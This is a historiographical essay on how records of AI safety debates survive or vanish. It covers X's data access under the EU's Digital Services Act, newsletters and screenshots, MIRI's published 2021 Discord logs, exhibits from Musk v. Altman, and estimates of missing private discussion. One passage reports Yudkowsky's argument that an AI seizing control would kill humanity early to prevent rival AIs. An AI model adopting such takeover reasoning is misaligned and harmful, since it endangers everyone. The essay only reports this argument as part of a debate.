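The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give eligible researchers access to public data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the act, partly because X's terms barred researchers from collecting public information independently (Pingen, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, attribute €40 million of the fine to the failures on researchers' access.

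X then produced a plan to comply, which the Commission accepted on 16 July 2026. X promised to process applications faster, give eligible researchers free access to public data and remove the contract terms that forbid them from scraping. It has until January 2027 to do this, and an independent auditor will check the result. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) acknowledges that the board of national regulators found the plan insufficient.

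Researchers' access to X's data will probably help historians of AI safety very little. X's contract limits this access to research on "systemic risks in the European Union", such as threats to elections, and forbids researchers to share the data with anyone outside their approved application. X could refuse a historian studying how alignment researchers argued in 2019.

The access may also omit posts that have since disappeared. Bekavac and Palmieri compared what users saw on TikTok and Instagram with what those platforms' research tools returned. Between 17.7% and 23.3% of TikTok posts became inaccessible within weeks, and the rate for political posts was about twice as high. They point out that X's promises do not prevent the same thing from happening there. X's promise on scraping is also limited, because the company could still block researchers' software by technical means.

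The act provides a separate route to platforms' internal data. The Commission adopted the detailed rules in July 2025 (*Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act*, 2025), and in May 2026 officials were still preparing platforms for the first requests. This route is also for studying systemic risks.

X asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine in February 2026. In September the US government asked to join the case on X's side, as Gulf News' *US seeks to join Musk's fight against EU fine* reports. The Commission says it will defend its decision. X has been complying so far, but it might have less reason to continue if it wins.

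### Copies in newsletters and screenshots

Many posts survive because somebody quoted them elsewhere. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, for example, publishes long weekly round-ups of AI news in which he reproduces many posts and replies. An emailed newsletter leaves a copy with every subscriber, as the old mailing lists did. Journalists quote posts too, and people who disagree with a post often screenshot it before they answer.

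How a writer reproduces a post affects whether it lasts. Copied text stays on the page even if the original is deleted. An embedded post loads its contents from X, so it can go blank when the author deletes the post. X also requires websites that display posts through its tools to remove any that are no longer available. Typing out a post or taking a screenshot doesn't involve agreeing to that rule, so these informal copies can outlast a careful academic dataset.

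In Pew's sample, half of the tweets that disappeared were gone within six days of being posted. A writer who saves posts every day will catch many deleted posts that someone collecting weekly would miss, though publishing a post after its author has withdrawn it may be discourteous.

The people who make these copies choose posts for their own purposes, and they tend to pick well-known authors and posts that make a point in a sentence or two. A provocative claim is more likely to get into a newsletter than the patient reply underneath it, or the author's admission the next day that the claim went too far. Pew found that replies were less likely than other tweets to disappear, so X may still have replies to posts that survive only in newsletters, and a historian would have to match the two. Critics also take screenshots of posts they expect someone to delete, so the copies over-represent people's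 worst moments.

A round-up writer's opinions also affect which posts they choose. Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous will notice different posts from someone who doesn't, even if both try to be fair. Historians can partly correct for this by comparing newsletters with different views. But they can't use newsletters to estimate how common an opinion was, however many they read, because the writers didn't choose posts at random.

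Screenshots need more caution than copied text. Anyone can alter the words on a web page and take a screenshot in a minute or two. A genuine screenshot may show no web address and only a relative time such as "3h", and it usually leaves out the surrounding conversation. If the original is gone and the Internet Archive has no copy, the historian may have only the word of the person who posted the screenshot.

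Researchers can make the most complete copies of their own posts. X lets users download their data or fetch their own posts through the API for a tenth of a cent each, so 20,000 posts would cost $20. Publishing such a copy would preserve one side of each argument, and readers could follow both sides only if the other participants published theirs too.

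## How does private discussion become public later?

Private writing about AI safety becomes public when someone with a copy releases it or a court makes them release it. Some researchers have published their own conversations. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI forced the release of emails and texts going back to 2015, and journalists have obtained other messages from people inside the companies. The people who released this material also chose what to include, usually for reasons that had little to do with leaving a balanced record.

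### Participants publish their own conversations

In September 2021 Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in private Discord channels about how hard it would be to align advanced AI. MIRI had set up the channels, and Nate Soares moderated the discussion, which ran from 5 to 8 September and resumed on 14 September. Paul Christiano, Jaan Tallinn (a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work) and several others joined later. MIRI began publishing the conversations in November.

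The posts mix chat messages, passages from Google Docs, and comments in the margins of those documents. MIRI gave each kind of text its own colour, and each contribution has a name and a date. On 18 September, for example, Tallinn posted a link in the chat to a document with his reactions to the debate. Yudkowsky commented on individual sentences the same day, Tallinn answered over the next two days, and Yudkowsky was still replying on 25 September.

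Some of the most useful material is in margin comments. Tallinn had suggested that an AI taking over would go after distant galaxies first and could deal with the solar system later. Yudkowsky answered that it would kill everyone early to stop people from building a rival AI, and Tallinn admitted that he had somehow overlooked this. Yudkowsky also conceded, in half a sentence of a comment on someone else's Google Doc, that AI in the 2010s had improved much faster and earlier than in the picture he had argued for in his 2008 debate with Hanson. Anyone writing about that debate would want to cite this concession.

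Tallinn wrote at the top of his document that others could share his comments without asking him, as long as they respected any limits on sharing the debate itself. MIRI described the transcripts as a complete record of the channels. Its staff fixed typos and a few confusing sentences, added links, and moved some messages to make the conversation easier to follow, marking the moves with extra timestamps. They removed the names of people who did not want to appear, but said they had removed nothing else of substance. Rob Bensinger of MIRI added background reading for newcomers to one post and dated his note 23 November so that nobody would mistake it for part of the September exchange.

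The participants probably wrote with outside readers in mind. Tallinn remarked on 18 September that the debate would need "a strong distillation step" before it was publishable, so publication was already a possibility during the discussion. The logs are franker than essays, but they aren't evidence of what the same people say when they are sure nobody else will read it.

In a later discussion on the EA Forum, Bensinger argued that people should publish many more long, unedited logs. He thought that on the most uncertain subjects, readers learn more from watching someone reason than from reading their conclusions. Polished essays tend to replace a person's real reasons with more respectable ones. When many colleagues review a draft, it also drifts towards the group's view, and readers may then mistake one shared opinion for several independent ones. If his own reasoning was flawed, he wanted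 people to see that and trust him less. He still wanted somebody to summarize the logs briefly and people to feel free to talk in private.

His critic said that people in the field took MIRI seriously whatever it wrote, so its willingness to be sloppy in public did little to help less established people. The critic added that MIRI's flawed criticisms might discourage them from speaking, and that vague hunches and first impressions have obvious downsides for readers. The critic would have been "way more excited" to see more theory from MIRI than more dialogues.

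Bensinger has the better argument about what helps historians, because a log shows when someone changed their mind and what persuaded them, which finished papers rarely include. The critic may still be right about what helps the field.

Publishing by consent leaves out anyone who says no, or whose employer objects, like the OpenAI researcher in Conjecture's 2022 debates. Participants can also agree to publish with gaps, as Soares did when he redacted parts of the OpenAI draft he had annotated. The organiser decides whom to invite, and MIRI invited people who already had a reputation for thinking about alignment, so we can learn a lot from the 2021 logs about a dozen or so prominent people and very little about anyone else.

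### What Musk's lawsuit brought out

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, left its board in 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. In 2024 he sued, accusing Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of betraying a shared plan to keep it a nonprofit. The case, Musk v. Altman, went to trial in a federal court in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026. Before a trial like this, the lawsuit goes through *discovery*, in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Each side's lawyers then choose the documents that help their case and put them in court filings or show them to the jury.

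OpenAI started publishing emails before the jury saw any. Fortune (2024) reported in March that the company had reproduced several of Musk's messages in a blog post to show that he had supported its fundraising. In one, from December 2018, he wrote, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." In the same exchange, he put OpenAI's chance of mattering beside Google at 0% unless it changed dramatically. The line about billions can be read as support for raising money or as a reason to give up. In December 2024, according to Engadget's *OpenAI published more of Elon Musk’s emails*, OpenAI released a long timeline of emails, texts and legal filings to show that Musk had wanted a for-profit company with himself in charge. The emails were real, but OpenAI, a party to the case, chose which ones to publish.

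Discovery produced thousands of pages, scattered across filings that few people would read in order. A LessWrong user who found the emails valuable but couldn't find a readable collection made one. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* puts the released messages in a single public post. It starts with a May 2015 email in which Altman told Musk he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. Altman thought the answer was "almost definitely not", so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first.

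Brockman's private journal attracted more attention. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer questioned him about a 2017 entry that included the line "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Brockman had just testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion. Yuan's *Personal diary of OpenAI’s Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit* (2026) reports that the lawyer also pointed to reservations Brockman had recorded about converting OpenAI to a for-profit company, and that Brockman answered that he had never promised Musk to keep it a nonprofit. A diary is as close as a historian gets to someone's unguarded thinking, but a hostile lawyer chose these passages.

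Some of the messages were from November 2023, when OpenAI's board removed Altman and took him back within days. They include texts between Altman and Mira Murati, who briefly replaced him as chief executive. Mint describes another chain in which Altman discussed possible new directors with Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, and other executives there. One of the executives, Kevin Scott, vetoed a candidate with the words "strong, strong no".

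### What the exhibits contain about safety

Reporters summarised the exhibits as lawyers released them. *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, by Field, who covers AI for The Verge, is the fullest account of the early ones. Most of the correspondence is about money, job titles and control, but a few exchanges in the first three days' releases are directly about safety. Demis Hassabis, who appears in the table, is the chief executive of DeepMind.

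| Date | Who wrote | What they wrote about safety |
|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | Altman to Musk | Safety should be "a first-class requirement". A group of five, including the two of them, would decide how to use the technology when that was not obvious. |
| October 2015 | Altman to Musk | The two of them would start a Safety Board, as a "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous. |
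| November 2015 | Altman to Musk | The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, and researchers' contracts would refer to the rule. |
| January 2016 | Sutskever to Musk | Hassabis had called the founders' enthusiasm for open-source AI dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. Musk replied, "Yup." |
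| September 2017 | Brockman and Sutskever to Musk | The proposed structure could give Musk sole control of artificial general intelligence, and OpenAI existed to prevent such a dictatorship. |
| July 2018 | Shivon Zilis, an associate of Musk, to Musk | She had heard a rumour that some DeepMind staff avoided work email and met in a London coffee shop without phones, because they feared Hassabis was spying on their messages. |

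The January 2016 exchange took place a month after OpenAI's public launch. In the same message, Sutskever called sharing everything the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term, for the sake of recruitment. The public record at the time showed that OpenAI favoured openness, but not that its founders expected to abandon it. The private argument began partly from a public Slate Star Codex post, which Hassabis had linked to in his complaint.

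The rumour Zilis passed on is weak evidence about DeepMind, because she had heard it from Altman and one other friend, and all three were watching a competitor. But it describes a kind of discussion that leaves no record that a court could order released.

The exhibits contain many smaller gaps like this, where people arranged to speak and the written exchange ends. In March 2019 Altman texted Musk that he had some "mild Demis updates to share", and Musk agreed to talk by phone. In April 2019 Altman asked whether Musk had time to discuss Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, and in October 2020 he asked for advice on another investment. In February 2025 Musk asked Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, about a joint bid for OpenAI's intellectual property. Zuckerberg asked to discuss it live, and Musk promised to call in the morning. A historian can date each conversation to within a day or two but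 has no record of what anyone said.

One argument about AI safety entered trial evidence through a photograph of a trophy. Mint reports that Musk once called a company intern, Joshua Achiam, a "jackass" for challenging him over AI safety at a meeting. Dario Amodei, who then led a safety team at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, helped present Achiam with a statue of a golden donkey's backside. The judge inspected the statue and admitted the photograph. Jurors could learn from it that someone had disagreed with Musk about safety and that colleagues had admired him for it, but not what his objection was.

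### What the judge kept out

Judges admit evidence if it helps decide the legal claims, and a document that matters to historians may not meet that test. An exchange between Musk and Brockman is an example. On 25 April 2026, two days before the trial began, Musk messaged Brockman to ask about a settlement, and Brockman suggested that both sides drop their claims. According to OpenAI's lawyers, Musk replied that by the end of the week "you and Sam will be the most hated men in America".

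OpenAI's lawyers wanted to show the jury the message as proof that Musk was out to attack a competitor. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused, saying they should have offered it while Musk was testifying (Gold, *Musk wanted to settle with OpenAI just days before their courtroom showdown*). She had also ruled before the trial that nobody could present evidence of settlement talks. The jury never saw the message, but it became public because OpenAI's lawyers had quoted it in their request. Although the message is recent and widely reported, its published versions differ. It ends "so it will be" in Gold's report for CNN and "so be it" in Mint, so anyone who wants the exact words has to find the filing.

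Some of what the judge excluded had more to do with safety. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) lists her decisions:

- She kept out a former OpenAI executive's social media posts of 17 May 2024 about why he had left. The order does not name him, but that was the day Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, explained his resignation on X. The posts were hearsay, meaning statements made outside court and offered as proof of what they assert, and she found them irrelevant to the argument Musk wanted them for, which was about the time limit.
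- She let witnesses testify that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about Altman's dismissal in 2023, but not that a prominent firm had investigated it independently. She did not want a "mini-trial" on the investigation.
- Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and Musk's expert on AI safety, could testify that AI posed substantial risks and that companies had strong incentives to pursue it anyway. He could not give his opinion that the risks might become catastrophic, because he relied on other people's estimates of the chance of human extinction, which he had not analysed and did not adopt as his own.

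These are reasonable decisions for a judge, but they leave the trial transcript without several of the main documents in the history of OpenAI's safety disputes. In this case the executive's posts were already public, so a historian who knew to look for them would lose nothing.

Daily Journal's *Judge closes Musk-OpenAI hearing, signals possible split trial ahead* (2026) reported in April that the judge had also closed a key hearing to the public. Microsoft, which Musk had also sued, asked to hide commercially sensitive passages. But in her March order, the judge had refused most of the requests it covered to seal documents, and had allowed Musk to black out only one sentence in the papers he had asked to seal.

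### The verdict, and where the exhibits are now

By the time of the trial, Musk had cut more than 20 claims to two: breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late, and Gonzalez Rogers then dismissed the case (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Because the jury decided on the time limit, its verdict does not show whether it thought OpenAI had broken any promise or whose account of the early years it believed. A week earlier, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) had observed that no smoking gun had appeared after two weeks of testimony. Historians must therefore weigh the documents and competing testimony themselves.

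It is uncertain whether the exhibits will still be available in twenty years. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026) required lawyers to make each admitted exhibit public by 3 p.m. the same day. The judge told the two sides to agree on how to post the exhibits but did not say how long they had to stay online, and the order names no library or archive to take them. With the case over, the lawyers have little reason to keep paying for a website.

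Court filings are a safer record than trial exhibits because they go on the docket, the official list of documents in a case, which people can read through PACER, the federal courts' paid online system. Exhibits shown to a jury do not normally go on the docket unless somebody attaches them to a filing, as OpenAI's lawyers in effect did when they quoted Musk's settlement message. News sites and the LessWrong collection hold further copies or summaries. Field summarises the exhibits and quotes only parts of them, so readers can use the summaries to find a document but should check the original before quoting it.

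Audio of the trial is less likely to survive. The district changed its rules at the start of May to let judges stream audio of civil jury trials, but continued to bar video, according to Atkins (2026), in *Calif. District OKs Civil Court Audio Feeds Including Musk Trial*. The public could listen on YouTube from 4 May, but only while the court was in session, according to *Musk v. Altman trial* (2026), a notice on the website of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Musk had testified the week before the stream began. The rules also forbid anyone to record a jury trial, so the official transcript will probably be the only full record of what the witnesses said.

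### Leaks, interviews and books

Journalists can publish private material that participants would not release and no court has ordered released. On 28 March 2025 The Wall Street Journal ran an article by Keach Hagey on Altman's removal and reinstatement, adapted from *The Optimist*, her biography of him, published that May. She reported that Sutskever, then a board member, had sent fellow directors long documents accusing Altman of dishonesty, using emails that would disappear. Much of the evidence was screenshots of Slack messages from Murati.

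Readers of the article could not see the screenshots or the documents, and had to trust that Hagey's sources described them accurately. In a sworn pretrial deposition in Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever later confirmed that he had written the memo and sent it by disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. The company's Slack messages therefore reached the public through screenshots, a memo, a book and sworn testimony. The messages themselves are still private, except for any the parties have released.

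Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, another book on OpenAI from May 2025, draws on interviews with about 260 people and on internal correspondence and documents. Altman spoke to Hagey, while OpenAI declined to cooperate with Hao, so the two books have somewhat different biases. When they agree about an event, we can be more confident that it happened, unless both rely on the same few people, which is hard to rule out when sources are anonymous. Readers can compare the books with each other and with the exhibits, but they can't ask the sources what they left out.

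Gonzalez Rogers, the judge in Musk's case, faced the same difficulty. Musk's lawyers had questioned Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI director, about the Wall Street Journal article and wanted to use her answers. Gonzalez Rogers excluded the passages quoted from the article because none of the trial's witnesses had written it. But she considered it fair to ask Helen Toner, another former director, about an article in The Economist, because Toner had written it with McCauley. Historians don't have to follow the rules of evidence, but the distinction is useful to them too, because Toner and McCauley are answerable for their article in a way that an unnamed source is not.

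By 2026 reporters could rely on trial exhibits instead of leaks. Mint's account uses texts between Altman and Zilis about how to manage Musk's moods, and an early email showing that part of Brockman's pay had come from Altman's family office. Fortune (2026) quotes texts from February 2023 in which Altman called Musk his hero and told him how much his public attacks hurt. Readers can check these quotations against the exhibits as long as the exhibits stay online.

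Interviews and testimony can also recover conversations that nobody wrote down, but only from someone's memory. Musk told the jury that OpenAI existed because Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, had called him a "speciesist" for preferring that AI not wipe out humanity. This is one of the best-known private conversations in the history of AI safety, and the version in the trial record is Musk's own, which he gave to help win a lawsuit.

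### What former employees could not say

Former employees are an obvious source for the history of a laboratory, but for years OpenAI gave many of its own a strong reason to keep quiet. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, then a reporter at Vox, revealed that the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the share of the company they had already earned, which for many was worth more than everything else they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned because he lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign.

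Altman said he had not known about the threat to people's equity and that OpenAI had never carried it out. The company then told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, whether or not they had signed, and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it. When US senators asked whether it would also remove any other terms that could punish people for speaking, such as its power to exclude them from share sales, OpenAI repeated that it had never cancelled anyone's equity. A critic on LessWrong doubted that OpenAI would ever exclude people from a sale, but thought that leaving the question open kept former staff a little more afraid than they needed to be.

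This affects how historians should read people's statements and silences from before May 2024. A former employee's silence about OpenAI in 2022 is not evidence that they were content. Friendly public remarks from the same period are weaker evidence than they seem, unless we know that the speaker had not signed. Because the agreement was secret, readers at the time could not take this into account. Later interviews can fill some of the gaps, since people who were free to talk after 2024 could describe earlier events. But they would be doing so from memory, several years on, and after a very public falling-out between OpenAI and many of its former safety staff.

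### Who and what gets left out

Most private discussion that becomes public through lawsuits and leaks does so because people fell out. Friendly technical discussions seldom lead to either. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the trial showed how much the future of AI depended on "a remarkably small group of powerful tech figures and their personal rivalries". She may be right, but a lawsuit's exhibits feature the people the lawsuit is about, so they would give that impression even if researchers outside the group had mattered just as much.

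The legal claims also determine which subjects the documents cover. Of the nearly 40 exhibits that the parties released on 1 May, about 25 were donation letters, leases, tax returns and similar records, because Musk had to show what he had given and on what understanding. When safety comes up in the early releases, the discussion is nearly always about who would control the technology or decide whether to release it. The exhibits contain almost nothing on how OpenAI's researchers thought they might make an AI system safe, which is probably what a historian of the field would most like to know.

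In a LessWrong discussion of the OpenAI emails, a commenter who had read leaked correspondence from people in similar positions claimed that no serious discussion ever took place at the top, because none appeared in the minutes. Another commenter thought this overstated, because Altman and Musk had both read *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI, both had met Bostrom in 2015, and Altman had published reflective blog posts about the subject that year. The second commenter has the better evidence. Serious discussions may be missing from the released emails because a lawyer looking for broken promises has no reason to produce them.

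Small groups, such as volunteer reading groups and Slack workspaces for newcomers, are almost completely absent from these sources because they have little money to sue for and their arguments are unlikely to interest the press. The 2021 conversations are the main exception to the bias towards conflict and business, since they consist almost entirely of argument about alignment. MIRI published them within about three months, whereas the emails from 2015 took roughly nine years to become public. But the 2021 participants were also mostly leaders of organisations or well-known researchers. A junior researcher who had made one of their objections in a private channel a year earlier would not appear in any of these sources, and a reader would naturally credit the objection to someone who does appear.

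Private discussion can become public later only if a record survives. Emails from 2015 reached the court because several people had kept their mail for a decade, while Signal messages set to disappear would have been gone within weeks. Some of the emails are also incomplete. On 22 November 2015, while OpenAI's co-founders were still looking for a name, Brockman sent Musk the latest draft of the blog post that would announce it. He sent the draft as a link to Quip, an online document service, so the email is now public but the draft's text is not in it.

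## How much of the history is missing, and what mistakes does that cause?

Nobody can measure how much of the history is missing, because deleted messages and unrecorded conversations leave nothing to count. Even people in the field couldn't tell how much private discussion there was. On LessWrong, Wei Dai once responded to a public post about AI strategy by saying that a fair amount of research on the subject was going on privately at places like the Future of Humanity Institute and OpenAI. One of the post's writers replied that they hoped to find out how much of this was explicit research and how much was "just people talking and sharing implicit models".

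A total would also say little about what mattered, but we can still set rough limits on the size of the gap.

### An estimate from comments on drafts

Dai's 2019 comparison of private drafts with Alignment Forum posts suggests that a draft gets ten comments for every one on a post. At that ratio, 77% of comments would be private if one post in three had a private draft (10 private comments for every 3 public), and 33% would be if one post in twenty did (10 for every 20).

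If *p* is the share of posts that had a draft, the private share of comments is 10*p* / (1 + 10*p*). Many comments on drafts are minor corrections. The last column of the table leaves these out, on the assumption that they make up half of all draft comments.

| Posts that had a private draft | Private share of all comments | Private share without minor corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 33% | 20% |
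| 1 in 10 | 50% | 33% |
| 1 in 3 | 77% | 63% |
| All | 91% | 83% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Reading the acknowledgements in a sample of posts could narrow the range, since an author who thanks people for comments on a draft presumably shared one before publishing. Dai used acknowledgements this way when he judged that the strategy post came from people with few links to the private discussions.

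The estimate could be wrong in either direction. It leaves out email, chat, meetings and drafts that never became posts, all of which would raise the private share. But the tenfold ratio was only an impression and may be too high.

*From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study of how LessWrong users discussed AI risk between November 2021 and November 2023, collected 901 posts with 12,768 comments, or about 14 per post. At Dai's ratio, a draft of one of these posts would have drawn about 142 comments. If one post in twenty had a draft, people without access to the drafts missed about 6,400 comments, and if one in three did, they missed about 42,600. The true ratio for these posts was probably lower, because 142 comments seems like a lot for one draft and Dai was describing a different forum in an earlier year.

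### Private discussion can have different content

The missing discussion matters more if people said different things in private than in public, and Dai found some evidence that they did. In 2019 he reported that someone had given him access to a sample of the non-public discussion of AI governance, the study of how governments, companies and other institutions should manage AI. As far as he could tell, everyone writing in these Google Docs assumed that reasonable investment in technical safety would produce AI that was both safe and able to compete with less careful designs. They therefore saw the main problem as how to stop developers from neglecting safety to get ahead.

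Technical researchers were saying in public that there might be no feasible level of investment that would make AI both safe and competitive. In that case, countries would at some point have to cooperate to stop, limit or slow AI development, which is much harder than persuading companies to spend more on safety. Dai worried that the two groups did not know how much their views differed.

Dai's sample was small, though he thought it at least somewhat representative, and whoever gave him access had decided which documents he saw. One reader said his account matched their own impression of governance researchers who had little to do with technical work, with Nick Bostrom as an exception. Dai also compared governance researchers writing in private with technical researchers writing in public, so the difference could come mostly from their professions rather than from where they wrote. To separate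 the two, he would have needed private and public writing by the same people.

He knew of at least one person who had left an AI safety organisation partly because they thought building safe and competitive AI was too difficult, or at least that the organisation's approach would fail. Another researcher had told him privately that they had little idea how their work would eventually contribute to such an AI. As far as he knew, that researcher had never written this in public. If many researchers had similar doubts, the public record makes the field look more confident than it was.

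A participant replied that their own impressions were very different, but dropped the matter because they thought the two of them couldn't settle it without discussing particular people. Anyone reading the exchange today will find two opposite impressions without the evidence for either.

### Which historical questions suffer most

The gap does much more harm to some questions than to others. The table orders them from least to most affected.

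| Question | Effect of the gap | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What did people finally propose? | Small | Authors publish the ideas they want others to adopt. |
| Who had an idea first? | Serious | A private document may be years older than the first publication, but one dated copy can settle the question. |
| What objections did authors drop? | Very serious | The published text leaves them out, and a historian needs the comments on the draft to recover them. |
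| Why did an organisation decide as it did? | Worst | The reasons may be spread over many messages, meetings and calls, and the organisation chooses which ones to announce. |

What people proposed is usually the easiest part of the history to recover. Anyone can read the proposals in Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, for example, but when a LessWrong user cited it as public strategy research, another asked whether any public discussion leading up to it could be found. Proposals are hard to recover mainly when people deliberately kept their work secret, as MIRI did with most results of its closed research. Its researchers may have reached conclusions that they never shared with anyone outside.

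An organisation's decisions are at the bottom because even complete files may not explain them. Some exchanges in the exhibits from Musk's lawsuit, for example, end with an arrangement to talk. People also give different reasons to different audiences, and a manager may agree to a plan for reasons of budget or personality that nobody would write down.

### How historians can go wrong

A historian using only public forums might conclude that people who argued only in Google Docs had no views. In a 2023 post on LessWrong, David Krueger, an AI professor now at the University of Montreal, listed the reasons non-academic safety researchers gave him for not publishing in the usual machine learning venues. One was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

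Employers' rules can make a whole group go quiet at once. Transformer reports that from about 2022, companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI restricted what their staff could publish and post online. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who reviewed papers and blog posts, mostly for how they would come across. Someone who counted lab employees' public posts and found fewer after 2022 might wrongly conclude that the employees had lost interest in safety.

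The same employee said that people avoided some projects because they did not expect to be allowed to publish the results. In those cases there may be no private paper to find. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides. If so, OpenAI's publications from those years make its researchers look more optimistic than they were. Both accounts come from former employees, at least one of whom asked for anonymity, so we can't check them against the reviewers' comments.

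Historians may also give too much credit to people who post often. A researcher with 200 public posts is easy to quote, and later writers will quote them again because earlier ones did. LessWrong's voting system adds to this, because votes from users with high scores count for more in determining which posts other people see. Somebody who improved twenty colleagues' papers through private comments may appear only in the acknowledgements.

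Dating ideas by publication is another source of error. In Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a 2026 podcast interview, the head of Anthropic recalled writing a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In it he argued that clever new methods matter much less than a few basic ingredients, such as computing power, the quantity and variety of data, and the length of training. Amodei said that the computer scientist Rich Sutton put forward essentially the same idea "a couple years later" in his essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which was published in March 2019. A historian who knew only the published essay would credit Sutton with the idea and miss evidence of what people at OpenAI believed before the company began building much larger models.

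For some purposes, though, the publication date is the right one. If Amodei's document circulated only among colleagues, researchers elsewhere could not have learned from it, and if anything changed their minds, it was Sutton's essay. So a historian needs to know both when a person had an idea and when other people could read it.

Amodei's account also shows why a later recollection is a poor substitute for the document. He traced his hypothesis to 2017, but also said that GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote the document. OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018. He may have had the idea in 2017 and written it down a year later, or he may have been thinking of an early internal version of the model. If he wrote it in mid-2018, he was less than a year ahead of Sutton.

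He also said of the ingredients, "I think I listed seven of them", and then described all seven with examples from current work, including training on mathematics competitions. Without the original, listeners can't tell which parts he wrote at the time and which he added as he explained it, or how sure he was when he wrote it. He said later in the interview that when he first saw the effects of scale, in 2019, he gave his prediction about a 50% chance. The document would presumably show whether he was more or less confident before that.

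Stories also become neater as people retell them. *The misfit prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom, describes how he came to found the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In the version staff passed around, the university seated Bostrom next to the donor James Martin at a dinner, and Bostrom's talk about threats to humanity's survival won Martin over. Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, and a small part of it paid for the institute. Bostrom emphasised that there had been no single turning point. The profile's writer admits that the details are hazy after two decades and labels the dinner story as lore. A less careful writer could easily have presented it as fact, and there may be no letter or email to check it against.

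### What studies of the field have used

Scholars have begun to write about the culture of AI safety, and most of their evidence is public. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes how overlapping groups interested in effective altruism and the survival of humanity became one community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. It examines web forums, career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. It leaves out the rival community of AI ethics researchers, who concentrate on present harms, and is meant as an initial survey for others to build on.

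Each of these activities leaves text that outsiders can read. That text suits their question about how the community recruits and teaches people, because recruiters have to work in the open. It is weaker evidence for their claim that members have gained influence inside companies and policy organisations, since showing how a member changed a company's decision would usually require the company's internal messages. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a proposed code of conduct for researchers, cites the same study for the point that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation. People build much of that trust in private, so a study of public forums can find signs of it but probably can't show how it formed.

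*From Paperclips to Bombs* sorted 884 of its collected posts into those about "abstract" risks, such as a future superintelligence that wipes out humanity, and those about "tangible" ones, such as criminals using current chatbots to write malware. In a simple count, the tangible share rose from 28.5% to 39.5% after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The paper says this probably overstates the change, because many posts mixed both subjects, but more cautious methods also showed a shift in the same direction.

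They acknowledged that very active users might be over-represented and that their choice of subject tags may have missed some posts. On the first point, they noted that 454 people had written the posts and 1,622 had commented. That is good evidence that a few users did not dominate the forum, but the counts leave out researchers who discussed the same subjects elsewhere. They did not list private channels as a limitation.

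A move into private channels seems unlikely to have produced the shift on the forum, where the tangible share of posts rose from 28.5% to 39.5%. Suppose that of every 1,000 posts in the first year, 285 were tangible and 715 abstract. If nothing else changed, about 280 of the abstract posts, or four in ten, would have had to disappear to cause that rise, but the number of AI posts on LessWrong was growing at the time. The finding about the forum therefore looks sound, but we can't assume that researchers who did not post there changed their interests in the same way or at the same time.

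Interviews can record views that people have never published. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports on 17 interviews with people in the field between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked what might go wrong, which research would help most and what mistakes the community had made. Participants were asked to give their own views rather than defer to others. Because the interviewer recorded the answers at the time, historians can use them without worrying that participants' memories have changed over twenty years. An automated summary on the EA Forum lists possible selection bias and missing input from certain key organisations as limitations. People who declined to take part, or whose employers would have objected, may well have held the most distinctive private views.

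Historians of the earlier period could overlook material even when the archive was public. *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas posted on LessWrong, drew on the Extropians archive for 1998 to 2003. In the comments, Dai pointed out that a file on the archive's website blocked search engines, so none of its messages appeared in Google. He made a copy that search engines could read. He also found messages from 1996 and 1997 in the archive and asked why the timeline's author had thought that everything before 1998 was supposed to be private. These problems could be found and fixed without the Extropy Institute's help, but historians who suspect a similar mistake about a company's Slack workspace cannot check for themselves.

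### Is this gap ordinary?

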